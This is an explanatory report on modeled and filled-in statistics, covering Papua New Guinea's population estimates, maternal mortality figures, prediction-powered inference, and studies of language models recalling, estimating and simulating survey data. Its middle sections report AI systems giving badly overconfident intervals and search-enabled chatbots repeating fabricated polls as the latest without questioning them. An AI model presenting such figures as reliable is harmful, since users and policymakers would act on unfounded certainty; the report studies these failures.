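Papua New Guinea, which had no maternal data for the UN group in 2014, also postponed its 2020 census until 2024. In the meantime, researchers at the University of Southampton estimated the population with a model, described in WorldPop's *Modelled Population Estimates for Papua New Guinea, version 1.0* (2023). They had counts for 16,903 of the country's 32,100 census units, mostly from a campaign that gave out mosquito nets. The model related these counts to satellite images of buildings and to variables such as slope and distance to roads, and predicted the population of the other 15,197 units.

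The National Statistical Office's *National Population Estimate 2021* put the population at 11,781,559. The 2024 census counted 10,185,363 people, according to the office's *2024 National Population Census Final Figures* (2025). If the population grew by 2.6% a year, as the office calculates, it was about 9.4 million in 2021, and the modeled estimate was about 25% higher.

Either figure could be wrong. Transport and communication problems made the census count last from June to October, and RNZ's *Papua New Guinea's population surpasses 10 million, census data reveals* (2025) quotes an academic's view that the census failed to meet UN standards. Almost 60% of the difference between the two figures is in the Highlands. According to the census, two Highlands provinces, Enga and Southern Highlands, grew by only 1.0% and 1.3% a year. The census may have missed people there, many may have moved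 to the capital, or the 2011 census may have counted too many.

The model also has problems. Trees hide some settlements from satellites, and in 524 census units with counts from both ground sources, the two counts didn't match, so the researchers averaged them. If the campaign gave out nets according to household size, as such campaigns usually do, families had a reason to report extra members. WorldPop tested the model by withholding a random fifth of the counted units at a time, which can't detect an error that all the counts share.

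According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Mapping the Unseen*, an early version based on the satellite method put the country's population even higher, at 17 million, and the government suppressed the report. Census officials argued that in rural areas a building that looks like a house often isn't a household. The gap between the two modeled figures, 17 million and 11.8 million, is larger than the gap between 11.8 million and the census figure.

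Population grids divide the world into small squares and spread each area's census total over them, often with the help of satellite data. *Global gridded population datasets systematically underrepresent rural population* (Láng-Ritter, Keskinen and Tenkanen, 2025) tests five of these grids against resettlement counts from 307 dam projects in 35 countries. Dam builders usually count the people they resettle because they have to compensate them. The grids' population figures for the flooded land, from before the dams were complete, were all too low, by 53% to 84%.

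The evidence doesn't support the apparent implication that billions of rural people might be missing from the world's population figures. WorldPop's *Global population data experts refute claims of systematic rural underrepresentation* summarizes the grid producers' reply that their models assume lakes and rivers never change. A grid for the years before a dam was built can therefore show an empty lake where a village stood and place the villagers in nearby squares. When the producers included land up to five kilometers beyond the reservoirs, the differences largely disappeared.

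Koebe, Letouzé and colleagues (2026) point out in *Billions uncounted?* that 203 of the dam study's 307 sites were in China. Without those sites, one grid's error falls from 67% to 12% and the WorldPop grid's rises from 53% to 71%, so the study can't reliably rank the grids. In November 2026 the dam researchers added a note to Aalto University's *“Significant proportion” of world's rural population missing from global estimates, says study*. In it they accept that people in the wrong place on a map may still have been counted, and that their study doesn't estimate the effect on the world total.

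If a grid misplaces a village, a planner who uses it to count the children within walking distance of a clinic could be badly wrong, even if the district's total is right.

### Correcting a map with a small survey

The main repair for these errors is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed for combining a few measurements with many predictions. To estimate an average, the researcher takes the average prediction everywhere and adds the average error in a small measured sample:

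estimate = average prediction in all places + average of (measured − predicted) in the sample

Suppose a map of another country with 1,000 districts gives an average skilled attendance of 58%. Surveyors then measure 50 randomly chosen districts. Their measurements average 51%, but the map's predictions for the same districts average 57%. The map is 6 points too high in the sample, so the estimate for the country is 58 − 6 = 52%.

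The survey alone would have given 51%, so the map's benefit is a more precise estimate. If attendance has a standard deviation of 15 points, the survey's 95% interval is about 4.2 points either way. The map's errors vary less than attendance does, with a standard deviation of about 8.2 points if the R² is 0.7, so the combined estimate's interval is about 2.3 points either way. Surveyors would have to measure about 167 districts to get the same precision without the map.

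A poor map doesn't bias the estimate, but its errors vary a lot, which makes the interval wider. If the errors vary more than attendance itself, the interval is wider than the one from the survey alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a version that avoids this by multiplying every prediction by a weight, λ. A weight of 1 gives the formula above, and a weight of 0 ignores the map. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, and with a good choice of weight its variance is no larger than the survey's.

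The method requires a model that was not trained on the measured sample, because its errors there would otherwise be misleadingly small. The sample must also represent the population that the estimate describes, which is much harder to achieve where data are missing.

Suppose 200 of the 1,000 districts are too dangerous to visit, and the surveyors choose their 50 from the other 800. The map is 6 points too high in the safe districts but 20 points too high in the dangerous ones. The right correction is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 20 = 8.8 points, which gives a national average of 49.2%. The surveyors would still report 52%, with an interval from 49.7% to 54.3%, which excludes the true value. Statisticians can correct for places that were less likely to be sampled by giving them more weight, but this doesn't work for places that had no chance of being sampled.

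The method also needs new measurements, and Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud doubt that there will be many after the cuts to the DHS program. Their own correction doesn't need them because it assumes that k is the same in the new places as in the old surveys. Nobody can check that assumption without new data.

Prediction-powered inference corrects an average, but it doesn't identify the worst-off districts. To find them, Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues propose using the model to decide where to send surveyors. Neighborhoods almost certainly below the poverty line get aid directly, those almost certainly above it get none, and surveyors visit the rest. The funder limits the share of eligible neighborhoods that the procedure may miss. When the researchers limited both kinds of error (missing eligible neighborhoods and aiding ineligible ones) to 5%, the model's original intervals met the limits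 but left more than half of the neighborhoods for surveyors to visit.

In simulations, this procedure delivered substantially more aid per eligible recipient than the alternatives. The researchers tested it in countries left out of the training data, which is closer to real use than a random split, though all of these countries had DHS surveys. The limit on missed neighborhoods holds only if the neighborhoods used to set the intervals resemble the ones receiving aid.

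## Statistics produced by language models

The satellite maps in the previous section come from models with a known list of inputs, and the people who built those models could test them against surveys. A language model can produce a figure for any district or country in seconds, often with no list of inputs and no test of its accuracy. The figure's reliability depends mostly on how the system produced it.

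### Four routes to a number

A language model asked for Nigeria's maternal mortality ratio can look up the figure, recall it from its training text, estimate it, or simulate a survey.

| Route | What the system might do | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up | Open WHO's table and copy 993 (718 to 1,540) for 2023 | The source, year, definition and interval |
| Recalling | Reproduce a figure from its training text, perhaps 512 or 1,065 | Whether anyone ever published that figure |
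| Estimating | Combine what it learned about Nigeria and similar countries, and answer "about 800" | The arithmetic, if the system shows any |
| Simulating | Answer as 1,000 invented Nigerian women, each describing what happened to her sisters | The instructions and the women's profiles, if someone publishes them |

Any of the four answers can reach the reader as a single sentence containing one number. A system that recalls a figure may also recall the words "according to WHO", so a named source doesn't prove that the system consulted it. A link is better evidence because the reader can open it.

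For Papua New Guinea, a lookup gives the UN group's figure of 189, and a reader who follows the link to WHO's report can learn that it is modeled. If a model without search also answers "about 190", this doesn't confirm the figure, because the UN's estimate is probably in its training text. If the model instead makes its own estimate, it does roughly what the UN group does and infers one country's mortality from what it has learned about others. But anyone can recalculate the UN group's result from its published equation, which isn't possible for a language model's estimate. A simulation would produce an answer for Papua New Guinea as easily as for Nigeria, although the UN group had no observations from Papua New Guinea in 2014 to compare it with.

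### Faults that come with the training text

*Who benefits the most?* (2025), a study of Benin's free cesarean policy, reports that the country's maternal mortality ratio "gradually fell" from 510 in 2003 to 397 in 2017. The figures come from the World Bank's copy of the UN group's modeled series. The decline looks gradual partly because the model's covariates change slowly. The passage gives no uncertainty intervals and omits the World Bank's "modeled estimate" label.

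People who build language models copy estimates in the same way. *Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare* (2026) gives Nigeria's share of the world's maternal deaths as about 28.5%, again without an interval. With the ratio from the 2024 survey, the share would be about 19%.

A language model that reproduced either passage perfectly would still be repeating a prediction as a fact. Better recall can't fix this, and might make it worse because users would have less reason to check.

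FiftyPlusOne's *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026) explains why the American poll aggregator rejects AI-generated polls. One worry is that simulations and polls will draw on each other in a loop that no longer includes actual opinion. Health statistics could become circular in a similar way if a journalist publishes a chatbot's estimate and a later model learns from the article.

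### How much the models recall

Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026), in *NaijaFacts*, tested how well models recall official statistics. They asked eight models 100 questions about Nigeria's population and health, 81 of them based on the 2024 DHS report, and matching questions about the UK and the US. In English, the models averaged 49% to 50% on the UK and the US but 20% on Nigeria. No model scored above 31% on Nigeria in any language. On the questions from the 2024 survey, the average across all models and languages was 8.6%.

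Afolabi and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5, one of the strongest models, 6,689 questions about all 54 African countries. It got 98% of the politics questions and 96% of the culture questions right, but only 26% of the statistics questions. They think this is because official statistics are mostly in the tables of PDF reports, while models learn mostly from running text. That is plausible, but they didn't test it.

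These scores measure exact recall. The grader, a language model, accepted rounding but not materially different figures, so an answer of 500 for a ratio of 572 would get no more credit than 50. The models were told to give only the answer, so they couldn't add a range or a caveat, and a refusal counted as an error. Each question had one correct answer from one source. If a question about maternal mortality took its answer from the survey, a model that gave the UN's 993 would score zero.

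### Estimates with intervals

A rough estimate can be useful if it comes with a realistic range. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models for 400 estimates about health, personality and jobs, with a 95% interval for each. One question was what percentage of Germans score extremely high on conscientiousness. The researchers calculated most of the correct answers, including that one, from raw data so that the models would have to estimate them instead of recalling published numbers.

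The models' 95% intervals contained the right answer only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings. If the errors are normally distributed, the best of these intervals would have to be about 3.4 times as wide to reach 95% coverage, and the worst about 17 times as wide. The UN group's 80% intervals contained 81% to 89% of the observations that Alkema and colleagues withheld.

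Larger models were more accurate, with a median error of about 23% for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 90% for the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Giving the models more time to reason had no consistent effect. On questions from a US health survey, the models' median estimate was 18% when the true median was 40%. Asking more models would not correct an error that most of them share.

One of the test's four datasets, on conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure by country, comes from a research network that estimates its national figures with a statistical model. For those questions, the test therefore compared language models' answers with modeled estimates rather than measurements.

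Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, found the same pattern with a different set of estimation questions. The models' 99% confidence intervals contained the answer 65% of the time.

Both groups corrected the intervals with conformal prediction, a method that widens them according to past errors. Hobor and colleagues ask the model some questions with known answers and divide each error by the width of the model's interval to get a score. They then choose a high value from these scores and multiply it by the width of each new interval to get the margin on either side of the estimate. Suppose a model estimates a country's ratio at 600, with an interval from 550 to 650, and the chosen score is 4. The interval is 100 wide, so the new one is 600 plus or minus 400, or 200 to 1,000.

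After this correction, most of the intervals came close to containing the answer 95% of the time. But Hobor and colleagues set aside only about 30 questions from each dataset for the correction. With so few, the formula takes the largest score, so one bad miss sets the width of every corrected interval. The method also works only if the new question resembles those with known answers, and nobody can calibrate a model on maternal deaths in countries that have never measured them.

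### Asking the same question ten times

Users can also repeat a question and see whether the answers differ. This resembles multiple imputation, where Rubin's rule incorporates the variation between several filled-in values into the standard error. The variation should grow as the available information decreases, and Van Buuren (2026) tested whether it does in *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*.

The test used 400 passages from a reading-comprehension dataset, with one question for each. GPT-4o mini answered each question ten times with the whole passage, ten times with the first 50%, 30% and 10% of it, and ten times with none. Van Buuren then calculated two measures. Agreement is the share of the ten answers that match the most common one. Entropy measures how widely the answers are spread:

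entropy = −(sum of p × log p over all the different answers)

where p is the share of the ten that gave a particular answer. Suppose five of the ten answers are the same. If the other five also match each other, the entropy is 0.69. If they are all different, it is 1.50. Agreement is 50% in both cases.

On the 148 questions that depended most on the passage, accuracy fell to 0.05 as the text was removed, while agreement was still 0.52. Treating agreement as the probability of a correct answer would have overstated that probability about tenfold.

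Entropy tracked the loss slightly better than agreement did. With half of the passage left, entropy accounted for 24% of the variation in accuracy across all 400 questions, and agreement accounted for 19%. The gap between agreement and accuracy was most striking among the 148 questions, but van Buuren had chosen those questions partly by their entropy, which favors entropy in that comparison.

For 41 of the 400 questions, the model was right with the whole passage but gave the same wrong answer every time without it. One of these questions was what AFC stands for in a passage about the Super Bowl. The right answer is American Football Conference, but without the passage the model always answered Asian Football Confederation. Measures of spread can't detect this kind of error because the answers are identical.

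The same could easily happen with a question about Nigeria's maternal mortality. If the UN's figure dominates the training text, a model might answer 993 ten times out of ten. The repetition would show that the figure is common in that text, but it would not be evidence that 993 is more accurate than the survey's 572.

GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, and the answers in the test were names and short phrases, not numbers. Hobor and colleagues tested newer and much larger models and still found severe overconfidence about numbers, so the problem is probably not limited to old models. The newest models they tested were from late 2025, and later ones may do better.

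### Filling in tables and countries

Mangussi, Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Missing Data Imputation*, tested language models on a more ordinary kind of imputation. They hid up to 20% of the values in 29 datasets, then compared five language models with six standard methods, including MICE, the multiple-imputation method that van Buuren helped to develop.

On 20 well-known public datasets, the best language models filled in missing values more accurately than standard methods. When 20% of the values were missing completely at random, the error was about 0.19 of a variable's range for both Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 0.24 for the best standard method and 0.29 for MICE. Standard methods such as MICE did better than the language models on nine datasets that the researchers had generated themselves.

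The researchers chose the public datasets by asking Gemini for suggestions, because they wanted data that was probably in the models' training sets. Some of the apparent skill may therefore be recall. A health ministry's unpublished register would fall somewhere between the two groups, because a model would recognize variables such as age and blood pressure but would not have been trained on the values. On one of the public datasets, which has 1,014 records on health risks in pregnancy, a language model beat the standard methods in only three of nine settings.

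A language model can also fill in a value for a whole country. In *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action worldwide*, Powdthavee and Geiger (2026) used a Gallup survey in which about 130,000 people in 125 countries estimated how many of their compatriots would give 1% of their income to fight climate change. The researchers gave four models some facts about each country and asked them to predict each country's average answer.

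Claude 3.5 Haiku's predictions were off by about 5 percentage points on average, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by about 15. All four models made larger errors in poorer countries and in countries where fewer people use the internet, which also tend to have the fewest surveys. National income accounted for only 11% to 27% of the variation in the errors, depending on the model.

The models received facts that included a result from the same survey, the share of people who would give the money themselves. Claude's average error was 7.6 points when it had only the country's name. A model estimating the figure for a country without a survey would be in the same position or a worse one, because all 125 countries in the test had been able to support a survey.

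An ordinary regression on the same facts did about as well as Claude (4.8 points against 4.6), and anyone can inspect its coefficients. The language model's advantage is that the user doesn't need data from other countries to fit it. Powdthavee and Geiger suggest using the predictions as provisional signals in poorly surveyed countries and sending surveyors there.

### No listed inputs and no fixed method

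The UN group's regression has three covariates and gives the same answer whenever anyone runs it on the same data. Nobody can list the inputs to a language model's answer, because they include any training text that affected the answer.

Models also vary in how they fill in missing values. When Mangussi and colleagues first asked models to fill in a table, some tried to imitate a standard method, such as taking an average, and others wrote explanations instead of values. The researchers had to add strict rules, and if a model still failed three times, their program entered the column's average. A user with only the finished table couldn't have told which cells were filled this way.

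Small changes in a question can change a model's answer. Powdthavee and Geiger got larger errors when they gave the models the same facts as bullet points instead of sentences. Adding the survey result improved the estimates from Claude and Llama but worsened those from the other two models. GPT-4o mini's average error rose from 9.0 points with the country's name alone to 13.8 with the survey result.

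Accuracy also varies with the language of the question. In Afolabi and colleagues' test, the average score on Nigerian statistics was 20% in English and 11% in Yoruba. All eight models correctly answered in English that the 2024 survey had interviewed women aged 15 to 49, but only four did so in Yoruba.

Companies also update their models, so the same question can get a different answer a few months later. The UN group's estimates change between editions as well, but each edition includes a chapter on what changed.

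### Simulated respondents

Companies now sell simulated surveys. In a method researchers call silicon sampling, someone gives a language model a profile, such as a 35-year-old woman in a rural county, asks it to answer a question as that person, and repeats this for hundreds or thousands of profiles. Some companies build "digital twins" of real people from what they have said before. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports on a study in which the twins did not reproduce the views of the people they were modeled on.

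Answers simulated by language models vary too little. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compares simulated answers to 27 questions with answers from people in Singapore. The simulated answers varied less on every question, with about 24% of the variance of the real answers and so about half their standard deviation.

*How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), part of a Pew Research Center study, reports that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look almost universal. The study's overview, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), adds that the estimates were especially poor for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

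When a language model gives every simulated person the most common answer for their group, it removes the variation within groups and can exaggerate the differences between them. Suppose 60% of women and 40% of men are very worried about maternal deaths. If the model gives everyone the most common answer for their sex, all of the simulated women and none of the men will be very worried, and the gap will grow from 20 points to 100. Satellite maps, by contrast, make places look more alike than they are.

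Simulating respondents appeals to pollsters because real interviews have become hard to get. Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, estimate that about 0.5% to 2% of Americans will complete an interview when a pollster calls or texts. They copied the industry's popular approaches in four experiments, and digital twins could not replace human respondents in any of them.

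Simulating more people wouldn't help, as FiftyPlusOne points out, because they are more draws from the same model. If half of them answer yes, the usual formula gives a margin of error of 4.4 points for 500 simulated people and 1.4 points for 5,000, but the model's error stays the same. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026), a review of such methods, concludes that a confidence interval for a population needs a stated sampling design and some basis for estimating the model's errors.

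Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* checks simulated polls against the results of 14 races. The simulations had a root mean square error of 8.3 points on the margin between the two parties, compared with 6.4 for polling averages from the same day. The difference is modest and the number of races is small. Verasight, which also published the experiments by Morris and colleagues, sells surveys of real people.

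Maternal deaths would be harder than elections to study with simulated respondents. DHS interviewers ask women what happened to their sisters, but a simulated woman has no sisters to report on. Her answers could only reflect death rates that the model had learned from published figures, so a simulated maternal mortality ratio for Nigeria couldn't help anyone choose between 993 and 572.

### Simulated and invented polls in print

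The clearest case of simulated results passing for measured ones concerns maternal health. *Topline Results Maternal Health Poll* (2026), from the American nonprofit Heartland Forward, reports that 88% of Americans see maternal mortality as a serious problem and that nearly 60% of "respondents" have had complications in pregnancy or childbirth or are close to someone who has. No one was interviewed. According to a note at the end, a company called Aaru simulated the respondents.

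The figure on complications is a health statistic, but it describes events in the lives of simulated people. The results also show 51.1% of Black respondents and 28.8% of white respondents as extremely concerned about maternal deaths. The real gap may well be large, but simulations tend to exaggerate this kind of difference.

On March 19, the news site Axios reported the finding that a majority of people trust their own doctors and nurses (*Olivia Walton*, 2026). It later added a note that Aaru is an AI simulation firm. On March 31, Axios gave the 88% figure without mentioning simulation (*Heartland Forward targets maternal mortality*, 2026).

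Heartland Forward had disclosed the method, so this wasn't fraud. But its press release describes a "simulation-based polling methodology surveying general-population adults", which a hurried reader could easily mistake for an ordinary survey.

*AI polls are fake polls*, an article on the statistician Nate Silver's website, describes a poll in which the Public Sentiment Institute added 114 AI agents to a sample of 373 real people. Treating all 487 as real people would lower the calculated margin of error on an evenly split question from 5.1 points to 4.4, even though the institute had interviewed no additional people.

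Pollsters have also made up data in cases where it isn't clear that AI produced the numbers. *Synthetic everything is warping America* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that a polling firm admitted in August to faking results in two prominent races. According to AAPOR (2026), the American pollsters' professional association, at least one news outlet, a candidate and some poll aggregators had shared the fake results.

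*How a Fake Pollster May Have Hurt Real Candidates* (Greene, 2026) reports that a firm called Wedgewood Polls also admitted to fabricating data in October. FiftyPlusOne refuses polls that use simulated respondents, but that rule only works if pollsters disclose them, and it had included Wedgewood's figures until it examined the firm's raw data.

Solid cases are therefore few, and the best ones concern opinion polls. There seems to be no well-documented example of a published death rate that a language model made up. One would be hard to spot, though, because an invented ratio of 800 for Nigeria would look plausible beside the published figures.

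### The case for systems with search

Most of these faults affect numbers that a model produces without looking them up. Current systems can often search the web, which helps a lot with a question like Nigeria's maternal mortality. A good answer would give the UN's estimate, the survey's ratio and IHME's lower figure, explain that they differ mainly because they use different figures for how many women die of any cause, and link to each source.

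The World Bank's data series contains only the UN group's figures. Few dashboards show different producers' estimates side by side, and even fewer explain why they differ. Most readers could easily be better off asking a language model with search.

Afolabi and colleagues also recommend retrieving figures from official tables instead of relying on models to memorize them. For their own benchmark, a program copied the African statistics directly from the World Bank and DHS databases, so no language model could alter them. For the UK and US answers, an AI research assistant found the official figures, and four people checked and corrected them.

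But a search can find bad numbers. Innovating for the Public Good (2026), in *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS*, collected 151,872 answers about the 2026 US elections from seven AI and search services. Of these, 869 quoted one of Wedgewood's fabricated polls, mostly from poll aggregators. In the Georgia races, 34 of 122 such answers presented the poll as the latest one, and none of those reviewed questioned the pollster. The answers accurately reported what the aggregators displayed, and the aggregators' staff hadn't noticed the fabrication either. Copilot repeated the figures 298 times and Gemini 13 times.

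Search can also mislead when nobody has published the figure. In a small trial, Hobor and colleagues let some of the models they tested search the web. The median error rose by 140% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 77% for Gemini 3 Pro. It halved for GPT-5.2, but on too few questions to rule out chance. Most of the requested figures had never been published, so the searches probably turned up numbers for a different group or year.

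Data gaps create the same situation. A search about Papua New Guinea will mostly find pages that repeat the UN group's estimate of 189, and an answer that links to five of them can look as if it has five sources.

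## How a filled-in number should state its uncertainty

Ministry staff told WHO that policymakers and journalists want a single figure. AbouZahr and colleagues therefore concluded that uncertainty intervals "may be of limited practical use" when officials have to decide what to do next. They asked for better ways of explaining uncertainty to people who aren't statisticians, having found few good examples.

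A minister deciding whether to hire more midwives can't do much with a range of 718 to 1,540 maternal deaths per 100,000 live births. But if the minister sees only the UN's figure of 993 for Nigeria, they will probably take it for a count, and may never learn that the latest survey found 572.

### The argument against a single figure

In *The lure of incredible certitude*, the economist Charles Manski (2019) uses "incredible certitude" to describe exact figures that the evidence can't support. Researchers produce many such figures because clients ask for them. Manski's 2018 working paper with the same title gives an example from 1988, when he presented early work on ranges and the econometrician Jerry Hausman objected that a client needs a single number and can't use a range.

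Manski replies that scientists who want people to believe what they know should be open about what they don't know. He also argues that people who take a figure as exact make worse decisions, because they see no reason to pay for better information or to split their money between options.

In an invented example, a ministry thinks its maternal mortality ratio is equally likely to be 1,000 or 600, and it can fund one of two programs. The first would prevent 500 deaths if the ratio is 1,000 and 200 if it is 600. The second would prevent 300 deaths either way. A survey that would reveal the true ratio costs 5% of the budget.

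Without the survey, the first program is the better choice, preventing an average of 350 deaths. With the survey, the ministry can pick the first program if the ratio is 1,000 and the second if it is 600, which prevents an average of 400. Paying for the survey reduces that to 380, which is still more than 350. But a ministry that accepts 1,000 as a fact expects the first program to prevent 500 deaths without the survey and 475 with it, so it would see the survey as a waste of money.

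Manski also considers two possible reasons for giving a single figure. One is that the public can't cope with uncertainty, but psychological research shows only that people differ a lot in how they handle it. The other is that acting on one assumed value saves effort, which can be worthwhile if that value is very likely to be right and checking the alternatives would take a lot of work.

The best justification for giving a single number is coordination. The US government allocates seats in the House of Representatives by census population, and each state has to accept one number, whatever its errors. The Global Fund's formula for dividing money between countries is similar. Manski argues that even then the producer can publish the uncertainty beside the official figure. He suggests that the Congressional Budget Office, which predicts what proposed US laws will cost, add a low and a high estimate,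 such as the 10th and 90th percentiles, which would give an 80% interval like the UN's.

### Cherry-picking and inaction

Stating uncertainty also has risks. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, describe the worry that political opponents will use it to challenge policymakers or cast doubt on scientists. Nigeria's government could accurately quote the lower end of the UN's interval, 718, and a charity could just as accurately quote the upper end, 1,540.

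Leaving out the interval wouldn't stop a government from picking a low number, because rival figures such as the survey's 572 are already public. Someone who has seen "993 (718 to 1,540)" can at least recognize 718 as the low end.

The other worry, raised by AbouZahr and colleagues, is that conflicting estimates can become a reason to do nothing if nobody explains why they differ. Whether the conflict should delay a decision depends on the decision. The UN's goal is a global maternal mortality ratio below 70 deaths per 100,000 live births by 2030. Nigeria's ratio is about eight times that according to the survey and 14 times according to the UN's model, so nobody needs to wait for an agreed figure before training midwives. A donor dividing a fixed sum between Nigeria and Chad has more reason to care which figure is right. Producers of estimates could reduce needless delay by pointing out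 which decisions the uncertainty affects.

### What readers do with a range

Some researchers have argued that openness about uncertainty does more harm than good because it reduces trust. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020).

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), or a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". They then rated how uncertain the number seemed and how much they trusted it and the people who wrote the report. Higher scores mean more uncertainty or more trust, and the trust scales run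 from 1 to 7.

| Version | Uncertainty of the number | Trust in the number | Trust in the writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single figure | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Figure and range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Figure and vague sentence | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range lowered trust in the number by 0.17 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant, and the vague sentence lowered it by 0.75. When the four online experiments were pooled, trust in the number fell by 0.15 with ranges and 0.55 with vague sentences. Ranges had almost no effect on trust in the source.

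The third experiment compared several formats in an invented news story about a fall in unemployment of 116,000. People trusted "116,000 (range between 17,000 and 215,000)" about as much as the bare figure. They trusted it less when they saw only the two ends of the range, or "116,000 (±99,000)", which contains the same information. Adding the word "estimated" affected neither trust nor how certain readers thought the number was, yet careful newspapers often rely on that word alone when they report health statistics.

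The last experiment took place on the BBC News website in October 2019. Readers of a real story saw that unemployment had risen to 3.9%, either with or without the range "between 3.7% and 4.1%". Those who saw the range thought the figure was slightly more uncertain, but trusted it just as much. The 1,531 participants had volunteered, so they may have been more interested in statistics than most readers.

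Kerr and colleagues repeated the test early in the COVID-19 pandemic with 10,519 people in 12 countries. Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Some also saw the range, 10% to 34%, and others saw a vague sentence about the uncertainty. On a seven-point scale, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points and the vague sentence lowered it by 0.26. Only the vague sentence lowered trust in the source.

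These results are reassuring for anyone who wants to publish ranges, but they may partly reflect readers ignoring the ranges. In a follow-up with 2,309 people in the UK, Kerr and colleagues gave a forecast of 591 COVID-19 deaths a day, and some people also saw a range of 371 to 1,081. People who saw the range rated the forecast no more uncertain than people who saw only the 591 (3.94 against 3.99). In the second experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, doubling or halving the width of the range did not significantly change how uncertain the number seemed.

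Trust is also an odd measure of success, because a reader who learns that the true value could be half or twice the published figure ought to trust it less. According to the review *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, people may respond better to narrow ranges than to wide ones, so producers might gain by understating their uncertainty.

None of the 12 countries was in Africa, and none of the experiments used a number as disputed as Nigeria's maternal mortality ratio.

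### People who use evidence for a living

Experts also neglect confidence intervals. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) studied officials, aid agency staff and researchers, many of them at workshops run by the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Participants stated what they expected a development program to achieve, saw results from new studies, and stated their expectations again. Vivalt and Coville varied the results and the width of the confidence intervals.

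The participants paid too little attention to the width of the intervals. After seeing the results, they were too sure of their conclusions, and their own 95% intervals would have been 31% narrower than the evidence justified. Researchers were no better at this than officials.

Participants took more account of precision when they saw a study's sample size instead of the equivalent confidence interval. People seem to find it easier to judge the amount of evidence than the width of a range. So "one survey since 2015" or "no surveys at all" might influence a minister more than an interval would, although nobody seems to have tested this with health estimates.

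Journalists mostly leave uncertainty out. Garro, Wisbar and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Journalists Visualize Uncertainty*, looked at about 900 online articles from 17 German- and English-language outlets and found only 75 graphics that showed uncertainty. Eleven data journalists at a workshop said that uncertainty takes time to calculate and draw, that readers may misunderstand it, and that a story needs a clear message. One suggested printing the average first and the range after it in brackets, to make figures easier to compare. This format also did best in the unemployment experiment.

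### Warnings on AI answers

The range in those experiments came from a statistical office. Chatbots usually show uncertainty through a general warning, a confidence score or a hedge such as "probably".

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 people a chatbot's answer to a question about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers were wrong, and the wrong drug answer gave a starting dose five times too high. Most participants also saw an indicator of reliability, such as "85%", a "high confidence" label, or a list of sources.

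The indicators made little difference. On a five-point scale, people rated answers with high stated confidence 3.77 for accuracy and those with low confidence 3.62. The gap between right and wrong answers was about the same. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust. The researchers showed both high and low confidence on right and wrong answers, so the experiment can't show whether an accurate confidence score would help people catch mistakes.

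Interviews with eight AI users suggested that a confidence percentage may not help because people interpret it differently. Some thought it was the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate or matched the source. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked the answer. A simple way to avoid this confusion for a statistic is to give a range in its own units, such as deaths per 100,000 births.

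General warnings don't seem to do much. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), warnings about AI health answers lowered people's trust in the system but not their confidence in deciding whether to rely on it. More detailed uncertainty markings can backfire. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a large experiment, marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more often without making them better at finding errors. Marking it on the relationships within an answer led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches. An elaborate display may give users the impression that someone has already checked the answer.

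Hedging words also cause problems when another language model reads the answer. According to earlier research reviewed in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), models convert words like "likely" into probabilities roughly as people do, but their prior beliefs about the statement distort the result much more than people's do. Numbers are less ambiguous, and models can learn to give them. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), models trained to express uncertainty in numbers did about as well as models trained to use words.

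### The GATHER checklist

Producers of health estimates already have a reporting standard, the 2016 Guidelines for Accurate and Transparent Health Estimates Reporting (GATHER). AbouZahr and colleagues reproduce all 18 of its items.

| Items | What the producer should report |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | The indicator, populations and years covered, and who paid for the work |
| 3–6 | How the producer found the data, the rules for including and excluding sources, any one-off exclusions, the details of every source, and likely biases |
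| 7–8 | Other inputs, such as covariates, and all input data in a file that others can use |
| 9–12 | An overview of the method, every step and formula, how the producer chose the model, and how well it performed in tests |
| 13 | How the producer calculated the uncertainty, and which sources of uncertainty it did and did not count |
| 14 | How to get the computer code |
| 15–18 | The estimates in a usable file, their uncertainty in numbers, the reasons for changes since the last edition, and the limitations |

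A reader would learn from item 4 that the UN group left out most pandemic-year registers that were less than 95% complete. Item 13 is the most useful for interpreting an interval, because the errors a producer leaves out can be larger than the ones it counts.

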